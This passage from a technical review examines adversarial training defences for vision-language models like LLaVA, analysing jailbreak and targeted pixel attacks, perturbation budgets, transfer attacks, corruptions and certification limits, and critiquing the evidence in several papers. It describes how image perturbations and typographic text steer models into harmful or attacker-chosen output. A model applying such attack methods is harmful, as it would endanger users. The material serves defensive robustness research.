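A more relevant test by Lu uses BAP, an attack that combines a perturbed image with a reworded prompt, and assumes that the attacker knows about the defence. BAP succeeded in 68 of 100 attempts on the original LLaVA and 2 of 100 on the trained model, though the second result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The description of the test gives neither a perturbation budget nor a number of attack steps, and the test doesn't separate the effect of the image from that of the prompt. These results are evidence that ProEAT resists some attacks involving pixels, but much weaker evidence than a test with APGD at a stated budget would provide.

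The ablations, in which Lu's team removed or changed parts of the method, don't isolate the effect of perturbed images either. For Bunny, training on text attacks alone left the average success rate at 27%, the same as without a defence, while training on image attacks alone cut it to 7%. Much of that drop was on text attacks. For example, the logic attack's success rate was 40% after training on text attacks and zero after training on image attacks. It is hard to see why training on perturbed images would protect against text attacks so much better than training on text attacks did. Each result comes from a single run of one epoch, and the runs may have differed in something other than the type of attack.

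A second ablation, on LLaVA, replaced PGD with the single-step fast gradient sign method. The average over the two image attacks was 17.5% with one step and 17% with PGD, as one would expect if the pixel perturbation contributed little to these scores.

The published figures are also inconsistent. Three of the paper's tables include a LLaVA trained with PGD at 8/255 that has an accuracy of 57.7%, presumably the same model each time. The success rates of FigStep and the query-relevant attack against it are 18% and 0% in one table, 4% and 16% in another, and 7% and 27% in the third. A judge based on LLaVA, a fairly weak model, labelled which replies were harmful. Differences of ten or twenty points between defences on these two attacks therefore mean little.

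ProEAT lacks a control group, such as the same LLaVA trained on the same 520 questions and refusals with unperturbed photographs. Another study from 2025 included such a comparison.

### Adversarial training on preferences

In *Adversary-Aware DPO*, Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on pairs of safe and harmful replies. Their method, ADPO, is easily confused with AdPO, which trains encoders. Both adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), but ADPO training favours safe replies over harmful ones, while AdPO training favours correct descriptions over wrong ones.

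Training takes place in two stages. The first produces an adversarially trained reference model. PGD changes the image to make the harmful reply, y_l, as probable as possible, and the update makes the safe reply, y_w, more probable on that image. A second term, with weight α, preserves normal answers to ordinary questions:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x+\delta, p), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{first}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x+\delta^*, p) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{util}} \mid x_{\text{util}}, p_{\text{util}})$$

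The second stage uses DPO with fresh perturbations. Writing π_AT for the reference model from the first stage, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x+\delta^*, p)}{\pi_{\text{AT}}(y_w \mid x, p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x+\delta^*, p)}{\pi_{\text{AT}}(y_l \mid x, p)} \right)$$

The formula sets a demanding standard because it compares the current model on the perturbed image with the reference model on the unaltered one. In an invented example, the reference model's log-probabilities on the unaltered image are −5 for the safe reply and −20 for the harmful one, a margin of 15 in favour of safety. On the perturbed image, the current model's values are −12 and −8, a margin of −4. The difference between the margins is −19, so with β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(−1.9), or about 2.04. The loss falls to 0.69 once the current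 model favours the safe reply on the perturbed image by as much as the reference model does on the unaltered one, and further training continues to widen the margin.

Weng's team used only 200 harmful examples. They took 80 image-text pairs from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models, combined 40 text requests with blank images, and made 80 more examples with lettering or generated pictures. They added 500 ordinary examples from LLaVA's instruction data to preserve the model's usefulness. Training updated small LoRA matrices on all linear layers. The formula limits the perturbation by ε, but the paper doesn't give ε, the norm p or the number of PGD steps, so readers can't compare the training attack with the budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 in other studies.

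The trained models were tested with two white-box pixel attacks on 200 harmful requests. MMPGDBlank starts from a blank image and computes a separate adversarial image for each request, while VisualAdv computes a single perturbation for all of them. The table gives the attack success rates, based on HarmBench's classifier's judgments of the replies.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5, MMPGDBlank | LLaVA-1.5, VisualAdv | LLaVA-1.6, MMPGDBlank | LLaVA-1.6, VisualAdv |
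|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 64.5% | 48.5% | 33.5% |
| Fine-tuning on safe replies | 76.0% | 19.0% | 22.5% | 6.5% |
| DPO | 33.0% | 12.0% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| DPO on perturbed images | 8.5% | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Adversarially trained reference, then DPO on unaltered images | 1.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| Both (ADPO) | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on safe replies reduced the success rate of typographic jailbreaks, which put harmful text in images, from 22.2% to 0.5% on LLaVA-1.5. MMPGDBlank, which uses computed noise, still succeeded in 76% of cases. It is therefore unsafe to infer ProEAT's resistance to one type of attack from its resistance to the other.

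The most informative comparison is between DPO with and without perturbed images, because the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and β were the same. On LLaVA-1.5, adding the perturbations cut MMPGDBlank's success rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, a difference of more than six standard errors on 200 requests. The other three comparisons also favour perturbed images, but each difference is smaller than two standard errors. Success rates barely changed for typographic jailbreaks (0.7% and 0.5%) or for text jailbreaks combined with images (9.6% and 9.1%). Adversarial training adds protection beyond refusal training, mainly against the kind of attack it includes.

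### Where the protection comes from

An adversarially trained reference model seems at first to be an indirect way to protect another model. In the version that applies DPO to unaltered images, the second stage includes no attacks at all, but MMPGDBlank's success on LLaVA-1.5 was only 1%. The gradient of the DPO loss suggests why. If u stands for the expression inside σ, then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, p) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, p)\big]$$

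The reference model affects only u, so it changes only the size of each example's contribution. It cannot train the current model to respond to perturbed images that are absent from the second stage. But DPO normally starts from a copy of the reference model. If Weng and colleagues followed this practice, most of the robustness came from the first stage, through the starting weights. That stage is plain adversarial training with refusals as targets. The paper reports no attack results for the reference model alone, so the contribution of the preference stage remains unclear. The comparison with ordinary DPO is also less controlled on LLaVA-1.5, because the version with the robust reference model used a smaller β and half as many epochs.

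Weng's team also tried perturbing vectors inside the language model, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, instead of pixels. On LLaVA-1.5, the MMPGDBlank attack succeeded 2.0% of the time against the full method, close to the 0.5% for the pixel version. But when they added internal perturbations to DPO without the robust reference model, the attack succeeded 31.5% of the time, hardly better than with DPO alone. On LLaVA-1.6, all three internal versions did worse than DPO alone, with attack success rates of 10.5% to 12.0% compared with 7.0%.

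SafeMLLM's vector-based training worked better against pixel attacks, perhaps because it puts its vectors at the language model's input, where the image's vectors also enter. Perturbations in a middle layer may be ones that no image could produce. A model could learn to resist those and remain vulnerable to the ones that images do produce.

Weng and colleagues also made a two-dimensional plot of the language model's last hidden states, the vectors from which it predicts the next token. In the original LLaVA-1.5, harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups, and both pixel attacks moved harmful requests towards the harmless group. After adversarial training, the attacked requests stayed near the harmful group, while ordinary fine-tuning didn't have this effect. A natural reading is that the attacks hide the harmfulness of a request and adversarial training makes it recognisable again.

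The plot would look the same, however, if the model had learned the noise shortcut of refusing whenever an image is perturbed, because attacked requests would also move to the harmful side. Plotting benign questions with perturbed images would separate the two explanations, since these questions should stay with the harmless group only if the model is responding to the request.

The other results rule out the simplest shortcut, which is to refuse only when the image is perturbed. The trained models also refuse most harmful requests that come with lettering or generated scenes, which contain no computed noise. ProEAT's results support the same conclusion. But a model that refuses when either harm or noise is present would also pass these tests, and neither study reports how often its model refuses a benign question about a perturbed image.

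Weng's team measured needless refusals on unaltered images. Their "false harm rate" is the share of harmless examples in MM-Vet, a set of varied questions about images, that are flagged as harmful. They varied α, the weight on ordinary answers, and chose the value where the curves for this rate and for attack success crossed. The two curves have separate vertical axes, so where they cross depends partly on how the axes are scaled. A developer would do better to decide how many needless refusals are acceptable and then choose the safest model within that limit. Weng's team acknowledge that their adversarially trained models became more conservative and sometimes handle harmless questions less well.

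### Can correct answers stop a jailbreak?

Refusal targets may not be necessary for every model. Malik and colleagues tested robust models that had no jailbreak training, using harmful prompts paired with images that a white-box attacker had perturbed to elicit toxic replies. The models produced substantially less toxic text than the undefended LLaVA at every attack strength tested.

This is plausible because a pixel jailbreak still has to work through the image. A robust encoder lets less of the perturbation through, so the language model's reply should be closer to the one it would give with an unaltered picture. If the model would have refused then, it will probably refuse now. But if it would have complied, making it robust to noise preserves the compliance. Let H_ε be the share of harmful requests for which at least one image within the budget leads to a harmful reply. The unaltered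 image is always within the budget, so

$$H_\varepsilon \ge H_0$$

Correct-answer training can bring H_ε closer to H_0, the model's rate of harmful replies on unaltered images, but only some form of refusal training is meant to lower H_0 itself. H_0 is high for LLaVA-1.5, since rewording alone produced harmful replies in up to 69% of cases in Lu and colleagues' tests. Their robust-encoder results are consistent with this, as the encoder reduced LLaVA's average only from 45.2% to 43.8% across the five attacks without pixel noise.

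One result seems to contradict this. On mPLUG-Owl2, another VLM in the study, adversarial training of the encoder cut FigStep's success rate from 32% to 4% without teaching the model any refusals. The most likely explanation is that the model became worse at reading text in images, which FigStep requires. Robust encoders often have this effect. In Malik's study, a FARE encoder lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions about written text from 42.9% to 31.0%, even on unaltered images. A model that can't read a harmful instruction won't carry it out, but it hasn't learned to refuse, and the same request might still succeed if typed into the prompt.

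Lower toxicity is similarly ambiguous. If a user asks for abuse directed at some group and the model replies by describing the beach in the photograph, the toxicity score is low even though the model hasn't refused. Polite, well-organised instructions for something dangerous can also score low, because the words aren't offensive. Malik and colleagues' finding about toxic output therefore doesn't establish that their models recognise or decline harmful requests.

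Evaluators could fill this gap by giving each model the same harmful requests with unaltered and perturbed images, and sorting the replies into refusals, harmful replies and irrelevant text. A model trained on correct answers should give a similar mix for both kinds of image. If most of those replies are refusals, the model may not need refusal targets to resist pixel attacks. If many are harmful even with the unaltered image, as the rewording results suggest for LLaVA-1.5, developers have to add refusal training whether or not the encoder is robust.

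## The perturbation budget in training, and robustness outside it

A developer who trains a model with ε = 4/255 assumes that attackers will change each pixel value by at most four levels, and that changes this small do not alter the correct reply.

Attackers who alter a picture that other people will see have a reason to keep their changes small, and the usual budgets come from this case. A change of 4/255 is 1.6% of the brightness range, 8/255 is 3.1% and 16/255 is 6.3%. Even in this case, ε is only a rough measure of visibility, because noise of 8/255 is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass.

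Jailbreak attackers supply the image themselves, so they don't need to hide the perturbation from a human viewer, and Malik and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 128/255 in their jailbreak tests. Attackers also don't need to hide perturbations in images that only software processes, such as those a VLM encounters while browsing web pages. A developer who trains refusals at 8/255 needs some other reason for the limit, such as a filter that rejects visibly noisy uploads.

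### How large can the budget be?

When the training target is the correct answer, ε can't grow indefinitely. Suppose two images x₁ and x₂ have different right answers, and no pixel value differs between them by more than 2ε. The image halfway between them is then within the budget of both:

$$\|x_1 - x_2\|_\infty \le 2\varepsilon \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \left\| \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1+x_2) - x_i \right\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad (i = 1, 2)$$

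An attacker can turn either image into this one, and no model can give both answers to a single picture.

Photographs of different scenes nearly always differ by far more than 16 levels in some pixels, so a budget of 8/255 doesn't make a dog indistinguishable from a cat. But it can erase faint details. If the letters on a sign are 14 levels darker than the background, an attacker can make them disappear by lightening the letters by seven levels and darkening the background by seven. Training then rewards the model for stating what was written on the sign, which it can only guess. With 4/255, the attacker can erase only letters that differ from the background by eight levels or less. With 128/255, they can turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle.

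A refusal doesn't depend on the details of the image if the harmful request is in the prompt. Developers could therefore use much larger perturbations to train refusals than to train captioning, although Lu and colleagues' ProEAT used a budget typical of captioning studies.

| Model | Training target | Training ε | PGD steps | Budgets in white-box pixel tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | Correct answer | 4/255 | 3 | Untargeted: 4/255, 8/255. Targeted: 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 |
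| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | Correct answer | 8/255 | 5 | Same as Δ²LLaVA⁴ |
| Align+AT | Correct answer | 4/255 | 3 | Untargeted: 2/255, 4/255, 8/255. Targeted: 4/255, 8/255. Jailbreaks: 16/255, 64/255, 128/255 |
| ProEAT | Refusal | 8/255 | Apparently 10 | Not given |
| ADPO | Refusal | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The training columns cover only the stage in which the attack runs through the whole VLM, and the encoders had their own budgets before that. ΔCLIP, the encoder in both versions of Δ²LLaVA, finished its pretraining at 8/255. A test of Δ²LLaVA⁴ at 8/255 therefore exceeds the budget of its instruction tuning but not the largest budget used in its encoder's pretraining.

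### A larger training budget can make a model worse

Wang and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they trained the same architecture at two perturbation budgets. The baseline, ΔLLaVA, had the robust encoder but ordinary instruction tuning.

| Dataset and attack budget | ΔLLaVA | Δ²LLaVA⁴ | Δ²LLaVA⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 4/255 | 100.1 | 104.4 | 95.4 |
| Flickr30k, 4/255 | 62.2 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
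| VQAv2, 4/255 | 59.6% | 64.9% | 61.0% |
| TextVQA, 4/255 | 29.8% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| COCO, 8/255 | 76.4 | 79.8 | 81.3 |
| Flickr30k, 8/255 | 44.6 | 47.2 | 45.0 |
| VQAv2, 8/255 | 41.1% | 43.9% | 52.4% |
| TextVQA, 8/255 | 17.7% | 19.4% | 22.5% |

Under attacks of 4/255, the model trained at 8/255 produced worse captions than the baseline, which had no adversarial instruction tuning. On COCO it scored 95.4, against 100.1 for the baseline. Under attacks of 8/255 it scored higher than the baseline, 81.3 against 76.4. Linear interpolation between the two attack budgets puts the crossover near 6/255.

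As with Align and Align+AT, the model with the stronger training starts from a lower score on unaltered images but loses less as the attack grows. Between 4/255 and 8/255, its COCO score falls by 14.1 points, compared with 23.7 for ΔLLaVA and 24.6 for Δ²LLaVA⁴.

Against attacks at 8/255, the larger training budget did not improve captioning on average. Δ²LLaVA⁸ averaged 63.2 across the two captioning datasets and Δ²LLaVA⁴ averaged 63.5, with Δ²LLaVA⁴ ahead on Flickr30k. The larger budget did help question answering, where Δ²LLaVA⁸ averaged 37.5% and Δ²LLaVA⁴ averaged 31.7%. A developer who cares mainly about captions would have little reason to train at 8/255, even if they expected attacks of that size.

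### Budget or number of steps?

The comparison has a flaw, because Wang's team raised the number of PGD steps from three to five when they doubled ε. They had a reason to change both. A perturbation that starts at one edge of the budget and has to reach the other must travel 2ε, so K steps of size α can cover the whole range only if

$$K\alpha \ge 2\varepsilon$$

With a perturbation budget of 4/255, three steps must be at least 2.7/255 each. With a budget of 8/255, three steps would have to be at least 5.3/255 each, while five could be as small as 3.2/255. Larger steps make the search coarser, so using five steps at 8/255 keeps it about as fine as three steps at 4/255.

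Separating the two effects would take two more models, one trained at 4/255 with five steps and one at 8/255 with three. Malik and colleagues come close to the first with one-, three- and five-step variants of Align+AT, all trained at 4/255. Three steps did best, though the lead over five was small enough to be due to chance. The extra steps alone are therefore unlikely to explain why Δ²LLaVA⁸ behaved so differently from Δ²LLaVA⁴. This inference is not certain, because Malik's team froze the encoder and more steps might matter more at a larger budget.

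A stronger training attack may bring so little benefit because three steps already achieve most of the possible increase in loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, a single full-sized step along the gradient's sign would find the worst permitted image, and further steps would change nothing. Adversarial training tends to make the loss smoother near each training image, so a model with a robust encoder may be close to this linear case. Each additional step also takes more compute, so developers have good reason to stop at three.

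### Smaller budgets and other algorithms

A larger perturbation budget includes every image that a smaller one permits. Training at 4/255 therefore covers attacks at 2/255, and a model's worst-case score at 2/255 can't be lower than at 4/255. But Δ²LLaVA⁸ showed that one model can still fall behind another when the attack is smaller.

Align+AT didn't fall behind Align at any attack budget tested. Under APGD-Ensemble at 2/255, Malik and colleagues found that it beat Align by 3.9 CIDEr points on COCO and 2.6 percentage points on VQAv2, similar to its leads at 4/255. Align is 7.5 CIDEr points ahead on unaltered COCO images, so even the 2/255 attack lowered its score by about 11 points more than Align+AT's. The budget at which Align+AT overtakes Align must therefore be below 2/255, at least for an attacker with this much computing power.

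Besides C&W, the team tested Align+AT against sC&W, a variant that produces smoother perturbations, and the results were again close to those under APGD. However, the published figures for these tests, at 8/255, average the scores on clean and attacked images, which halves any difference between the attacks. APGD, C&W and sC&W all search within the same perturbation budget, so these results don't show how the model handles other kinds of change.

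Attackers may also lack access to the model's weights. Malik's team computed perturbed images against one LLaVA and tested them on LLaVAs with different encoders. At 8/255, images computed against the model with ordinary CLIP cut that model's COCO score to about 2. A LLaVA with the robust encoder AdvXL-G scored 109.8 on the same images, almost as high as its clean score of 110.4. The attack also transferred poorly in the other direction, as images that reduced the AdvXL-G model's score to 46.6 left the CLIP model at 113.8.

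Transfer depended mainly on the encoder, even though all the models shared a language model. Images computed against FARE, which was fine-tuned from CLIP, reduced the CLIP model's score to 44.9. This dependence on the encoder gives a developer some protection against attackers who know only other encoders, but AdvXL's weights are public, so an attacker who guesses the encoder can compute perturbations against it directly. None of the models in this test had adversarial instruction tuning.

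A stronger transfer attack used five public encoders at once with a budget of 16/255 and 50 steps. GPT-4 judged whether each model's description still named the main object. The LLaVA models with AdvXLCLIP encoders were 10 to 12 percentage points more accurate than the best other robust model. The test had 100 images, so the standard error of such a difference can be as large as seven points.

### Targeted attacks at 16/255

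The most direct test beyond the training budget is Wang and colleagues' targeted attack. They chose six texts, including a false claim about vaccines, an insult and advice to sell stocks, and tried to make each model output each text for ten COCO photographs. The attack ran for 5,000 APGD steps with full access to the model, and people judged its success. At 4/255 it always succeeded on the undefended LLaVA and never on the robust models. At 16/255 its success rate varied widely among the robust models.

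| Model | Successes out of 60 | Rate | 95% interval | Average caption score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended LLaVA | 60 | 100% | 94% to 100% | 0.7 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 39 | 65% | 52% to 77% | 8.0 |
| ΔLLaVA | 33 | 55% | 42% to 68% | 18.3 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 16 | 26.7% | 16% to 40% | 21.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 12 | 20% | 11% to 32% | 41.2 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 2 | 3.3% | 0.4% to 11.5% | 37.0 |

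(The counts come from multiplying the published rates by 60, and the intervals are exact binomial ones.)

The comparison between ΔLLaVA and Δ²LLaVA⁴ is some of the best evidence that adversarial instruction tuning helps beyond its own budget. The two models have the same pretrained encoder, and training at 4/255 cut the success rate of a targeted attack four times as large from 55% to 20%, a difference of more than four standard errors. This improvement is far larger than the gains in caption scores under untargeted attack, perhaps because a targeted attacker has to make the model produce a whole chosen sentence, and training needs to disrupt only one step in producing it.

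The 3.3% figure for Δ²LLaVA⁸ is less certain than it looks. A second table in the same paper lists one more success, for the insult, which makes three out of 60, or 5%, with an interval from 1% to 14%. That table still gives the average as 3.3%. Both intervals assume 60 independent attempts, but attempts with the same text probably succeed or fail together. In the first table, both successes came from a single text. Six texts are also too few to show how the model would do against an easier one.

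The last column matters too, because an attack counts as failed whenever the model doesn't output the chosen text, even if its reply is nonsense. Δ²LLaVA⁸'s caption score averaged 107.8 under the same attack at 4/255 and 37.0 at 16/255. It mostly didn't output the attacker's text, but it often misdescribed the picture. Δ²LLaVA⁴ gave slightly better captions overall, even though it output the attacker's text more often. Neither Wang's team nor Malik's ran an untargeted white-box attack on captions at 16/255, which would presumably lower the scores further.

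A longer attack might also succeed more often. Wang's team got the FARE model to output the chosen text in one of 60 attempts at 8/255. Malik and colleagues, using 10,000 steps and three target texts, largely succeeded in attacking FARE at the same budget. The number of steps may explain the gap, but there were other differences. Malik's FARE encoder took larger images, which gave the attacker more than twice as many pixel values to change, and the target texts were short. Align and Align+AT withstood the same attack. No one has run it on Δ²LLaVA, so the true success rate of attacks on that model at 16/255 could be well above 3.3%.

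### Why the budget doesn't cover other kinds of change

Some attacks involve changes that no value of ε describes well. An ℓ∞ budget limits the largest change to any pixel value. An ℓ2 budget limits the total instead:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

Here d is the number of pixel values, which is 338,688 for LLaVA, so √d is about 582. If a model resisted every perturbation with ε = 4/255, or 0.0157 on a scale from 0 to 1, the inequality would guarantee resistance to ℓ2 attacks only up to a norm of 0.0157, which is the size of a four-level change to a single pixel value.

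A perturbation that moves every pixel value by 4/255 has an ℓ2 size of 9.1. With the same ℓ2 budget, an attacker could instead turn 27 pixels from black to white, roughly a five-by-five block, and leave the rest of the image unchanged. At 8/255, the equivalent is 111 pixels. ℓ∞ training doesn't include such concentrated changes, so the model's response to them depends on how well its training generalises.

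A patch attack replaces one region of the image completely, as a printed sticker would. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers only 2.2% of LLaVA's input, but its pixel values can change by up to 255 levels. Patches matter in practice because an attacker can put one on a real object without access to the image file. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Malik and colleagues tested ℓ2 attacks or patches.

An image outside the budget isn't necessarily dangerous either. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can change pixel values along a sharp edge by more than 200 levels, but the shifted picture looks the same and most models describe it correctly. The ℓ∞ distance is convenient because PGD can easily enforce a limit on it by clipping, but it doesn't measure how different two images are to a person or a model.

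### Fog, blur and random noise

Natural corruptions don't come from an attacker, and they usually exceed the perturbation budget. Malik and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severity levels, to LLaVAs with different encoders, and reported how much of its score each model lost between the mildest and most severe levels. AdvXLCLIP-L is the encoder in Align. The table gives these losses as percentages for some of the corruptions, so lower is better.

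| Corruption | COCO, CLIP | COCO, FARE | COCO, AdvXLCLIP-L | VQAv2, CLIP | VQAv2, AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 3.0 | 10.4 | −0.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 14.8 |
| Glass blur | 58.9 | 70.1 | 51.8 | 28.0 | 23.7 |
| Motion blur | 21.6 | 61.4 | 47.0 | 12.9 | 19.5 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 60.8 | 7.8 | 17.8 |
| Low contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 94.9 | 13.3 | 37.0 |

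The team conclude that their encoders resist corruption better than earlier robust ones, which is mostly right, although low contrast is an exception. The comparison with undefended CLIP is more informative. CLIP lost less performance than AdvXLCLIP-L on 10 of the 15 corruptions of COCO images. In fog, AdvXLCLIP-L lost 61% of its caption score, while CLIP lost 14%. Adversarial training of the encoder therefore seems to have made the model more fragile in some kinds of bad weather and poor light.

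The losses are measured from the mildest corruption level, so they exclude any performance already lost at that level. None of these models had adversarial instruction tuning, and the two studies report no corruption results for Align+AT or Δ²LLaVA.

Low contrast may be so harmful because it shrinks the differences in an image to a size that the training attack can create or erase. If a corruption reduces all differences to 5% of their size, two regions that were 100 levels apart end up five levels apart. A training attacker with a budget of 4/255 can shift each region by up to four levels, and so can create or erase a difference of up to eight. A robust encoder has learned not to rely on differences that small, so it ignores most of the information in the faded picture.

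Studies of the internals of robust encoders partly fit this. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the layers of an ordinary CLIP encoder one by one with those of FARE, starting at the input. It measured accuracy on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, under a strong attack at 4/255. Replacing only the first layer, which turns patches of pixels into vectors, raised accuracy from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention part of the next block raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining layers added little.

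The first layer had become a low-pass filter. It strengthened broad patterns of light and dark and weakened fine ones, where much of an adversarial perturbation lies. The output of the attention part hardly depended on the picture. For 500 random images, it had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the output for a plain white image, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. Nie and colleagues think the attention part directs attention to plain regions that small perturbations hardly affect.

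A defence of this kind works only against small, fine-grained changes. Fog is a broad, smooth change that passes through a low-pass filter, which may be why FARE performed so badly on it. The filter doesn't fully explain FARE's results, because FARE also lost more than CLIP to Gaussian noise, much of which is fine-grained. This was presumably because the noise was far stronger than 4/255 and the filter only weakened it. Nie's team analysed encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the findings may not apply to AdvXLCLIP-L or ΔCLIP, which were trained on web images.

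Random noise is also much easier to withstand than adversarial noise of the same size, because it isn't aimed at the model's weaknesses. The random-noise results therefore don't measure robustness to an attack with no limit on perturbation size. The closest test is the jailbreak attack at 128/255.

### Writing in the noise

Wang and colleagues ran a targeted attack on Δ²LLaVA at 16/255 to make it output "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing". To their surprise, the perturbation seemed to contain parts of that sentence as visible writing, although nothing in the attack is designed to produce letters.

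Perturbations against the undefended model showed no such writing and remained inconspicuous even when the budget grew. An ordinary encoder responds to patterns that mean nothing to people, and using these patterns is the easiest way for the attack to lower its loss. Adversarial training stops many of them from working. Because the model has learned to read text in photographs, writing the message into the image may then be the easiest method left.

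The budget helps explain why the writing appears at 16/255. On an even surface, an attacker can darken the letters by ε and lighten the area around them by ε, which gives a contrast of 2ε. At 4/255 that is 8 brightness levels, which the texture in most photographs can hide. At 16/255 it is 32 levels, about an eighth of the full range, and people can often read the letters.

This can be read as encouraging, because an attacker who has to write the message in the picture can no longer make the attack invisible, and a person looking at the image might notice it. The robust model also seems to respond to more of the features that people respond to.

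The other reading is that if faint letters at 16/255 can steer the model, black letters on a white sign may do so more easily, and anyone with a pen or an image editor can make those. Such an attack needs no gradients or access to the weights, and it lies far outside every budget in the table of training settings. Wang's team suggest adding images with misleading text to the training, but didn't try it. Neither they nor Malik and colleagues tested their models on text drawn in the image, and the FigStep results for refusal-trained models concern harmful instructions, not misleading captions.

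Drawn text also makes a correct answer harder to define. If a photograph of a motorcycle contains the words "Sell your stocks", a good caption might mention them. The model goes wrong when it repeats the words as its own advice and ignores the motorcycle. The training data would need target captions that make this distinction explicit, such as "a motorcycle beside a sign that reads ...".

The evidence for the emergent writing is a handful of pictures, and the team say only that these pictures seem to contain partial representations of the text. Researchers could check this by running text-recognition software on many perturbed images to look for the target words, with perturbations against the undefended model as a control. A second test would be to print the same sentence at full contrast on clean photographs. If Δ²LLaVA repeated it more often than ΔLLaVA did, adversarial instruction tuning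 would have made the model more dependent on visible text.

### Tests without proofs

These results do not guarantee robustness, because adversarial training, unlike a certified defence, comes with no proof that the output will stay the same under every perturbation up to a stated size.

The searches do not always find the most harmful images within the budget. In Malik and colleagues' jailbreak tests, the undefended LLaVA gave 573 toxic replies at 16/255 but only 503 at 64/255. Every image allowed at 16/255 is also allowed at 64/255, so the attack must have missed images at 64/255 that were at least as harmful as those it found at 16/255.

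Certifying a VLM would be hard. The best-known method that works for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. If that class has a probability p of more than one half under the noise, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below R can change the result:

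$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. A perturbation that moves all of LLaVA's 338,688 input values by ε has an ℓ2 size of 582ε, so this certificate covers an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level. The method also requires a fixed list of classes to vote on, but a model can word a correct caption in many ways. The random noise that Malik's team added to attacked images resembles the first step of this method, but it provides no certificate because it lacks the vote and the bound.

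## Losses in captioning and question answering

Robust models usually do somewhat worse than ordinary ones on unaltered images. In an end-to-end trained VLM, part of this loss comes from replacing CLIP with a robust encoder, and part from tuning the model on perturbed images. Wang and colleagues published clean scores before and after each change, so subtraction gives the loss from each. The captioning scores below are CIDEr. The last three rows are losses, so a negative number means a gain.

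| Model | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 121.7 | 78.8 | 71.5% | 37.0% |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 94.0 | 50.9 | 61.8% | 19.5% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 106.8 | 62.6 | 66.4% | 26.2% |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 80.0 | 74.8% | 42.7% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 116.6 | 78.0 | 73.8% | 43.3% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 108.6 | 66.0 | 69.5% | 38.2% |
| Loss from the encoder (CLIP to ΔCLIP) | 1.6 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −5.7 |
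| Loss from adversarial tuning at 4/255 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Loss from adversarial tuning at 8/255 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 4.5 |

Adversarial tuning at 4/255 lowered scores only slightly. Doubling the perturbation budget and raising the number of PGD steps from three to five more than tripled the drop on COCO and made the drop on Flickr30k seven times as large. Δ²LLaVA⁸ scored 9.6% lower than ΔLLaVA on COCO and 17.5% lower on Flickr30k. The drop may be smaller on COCO because LLaVA's instruction data includes many COCO photographs and none from Flickr30k.

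Wang's team used every available test image for these clean scores, so the choice of images matters much less here than in the attack tests. But each row still comes from a single training run.

### Which LLaVA is the baseline?

The robust encoder seems to have improved the model on three of the four datasets. Wang and colleagues claim superior robustness at "little-to-no cost" in clean performance, and this table supports that claim for ΔLLaVA. However, the ordinary LLaVA did much better in their second evaluation, which used the benchmarks on which developers usually report LLaVA's results.

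| Model | VQAv2, first → second evaluation | TextVQA, first → second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 71.5% → 76.6% | 37.0% → 46.1% |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 61.8% → 62.9% | 19.5% → 20.4% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 66.4% → 67.8% | 26.2% → 27.1% |
| ΔLLaVA | 74.8% → 75.9% | 42.7% → 45.1% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 73.8% → 74.1% | 43.3% → 44.5% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 69.5% → 69.4% | 38.2% → 38.9% |

The five robust models' scores rose by an average of 0.8 points on VQAv2 and 1.2 on TextVQA, so the two evaluation procedures can't differ much. The ordinary LLaVA gained 5.1 and 9.1 points, probably because the two evaluations used different versions of it. Wang's team don't comment on the change, but they label its encoder "OpenAI-L/14" in the first evaluation and "OpenAI-L/14-336" in the second, and elsewhere in the paper they use these labels for two different versions of CLIP. The first baseline therefore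 probably took images at 224 by 224 pixels, which makes small lettering harder to read.

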